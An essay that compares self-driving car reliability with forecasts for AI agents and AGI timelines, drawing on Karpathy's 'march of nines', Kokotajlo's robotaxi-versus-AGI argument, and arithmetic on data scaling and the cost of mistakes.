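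He now describes the work that follows a demonstration as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, and each further nine (99 percent, then 99.9 percent) takes the same amount of work. He said the team got through perhaps two or three nines in his about five years at Tesla, and that more remain. He thinks the pattern holds wherever failure has severe consequences, including in software that handles people's private data.

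Equal work per nine is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Under a power law with exponent a, each nine multiplies the data needed by 10^(1/a), so equal work per nine requires useful data to grow exponentially with work:

useful data after W units of work = starting data × 10^(W/(a × w))

Here w is the work needed to add one nine of reliability. If a is one half, each w units of work must multiply the amount of data, or its value, by 100.

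A growing fleet can supply the extra data for a while. Waymo's rider-only mileage rose from 7.1 million in October 2023 to 271 million in June 2026, a 38-fold increase in 32 months. With an exponent of one half, that would cut failures about sixfold, or about one nine every three and a half years. If the fleet stopped growing, the next nine would take about 130 years. Engineers can also choose better examples, simulate rare events or build models that learn more from each case. To keep to Karpathy's schedule, though, they have to find another hundredfold gain for every nine, and his evidence that they will comes from two or three nines at one company.

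Karpathy said this experience had "enforced" his timelines, apparently meaning that it supported them. He expects AI agents to need about a decade before they can work like an employee or intern. He listed abilities they still lack, such as learning continually on the job, instead of counting nines. He said a decade was his intuition after some 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

Patel objected that self-driving cars took so long partly because engineers had to build perception and common sense from scratch, whereas language models now supply much of both. Moving an AI model into a new job might then be like moving a robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that language models supply that much, because they still make many mistakes and have many gaps.

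### From cars to other work

Kokotajlo drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of driving, arguing that AGI might come before robotaxis. He defined AGI as a program that could replace any remote worker and outdo the best people at every important task, and robotaxis as a million ordinary taxi rides a day with no human watching and ready to take over.

Part of Kokotajlo's argument was about computing power. He estimated that running a neural network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla, while a company can enlarge a language model by buying more chips for a data centre. A reply to another post, *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, adds that cars can use more data but can hardly benefit from larger models, a major source of progress in AI. But cars may need large models less than Kokotajlo thought, since Waymo's researchers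 found that the best driving models are far smaller than language models trained with the same compute.

His argument about mistakes has held up better. A robotaxi that errs may kill someone, but a remote worker who sends an oddly worded message can apologize. The failure rate at which automation breaks even is roughly

the saving per task ÷ the cost of a mistake

Suppose a machine saves $10 per task. If a mistake costs $100, the machine breaks even at one nine of reliability, or one failure in ten tasks. If a mistake costs $1 million, it needs five nines to break even. The four extra nines would take seven to ten years at the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla. Self-driving cars can therefore progress slowly while work where mistakes cost less is automated much faster, even if every nine is equally hard to gain everywhere.

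But office work also involves rare situations. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that 99 percent of tasks require far less than human intelligence, and that employers hire people to handle the unexpected remainder. Kokotajlo raised the objection that AGI needs many more skills than driving does, so at least a few of them are probably harder than driving. He answered that AI might automate AI research before reaching either milestone, and that whoever achieved this would probably build AGI next.

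Cruise's mileage figures soon convinced him that robotaxis were closer than he had thought, but reports of how often people had to help the cars then convinced him that he had been right at first. Neither side has won. Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7 percent of his million. It is also debatable whether rides with helpers on call should count. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027, but no AI system yet outperforms the best people at every important remote job.

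Even work in which mistakes are usually tolerable can require more reliability when machines do a lot of it. Patel imagined a coding agent that must go seven years without a serious mistake, the standard he thought people set for drivers. He pointed out that an agent writes code so fast that it would finish seven years' worth of work much sooner. If a company ran a hundred copies at the speed of a human programmer, one serious mistake per seven years of work would mean one every 26 days.
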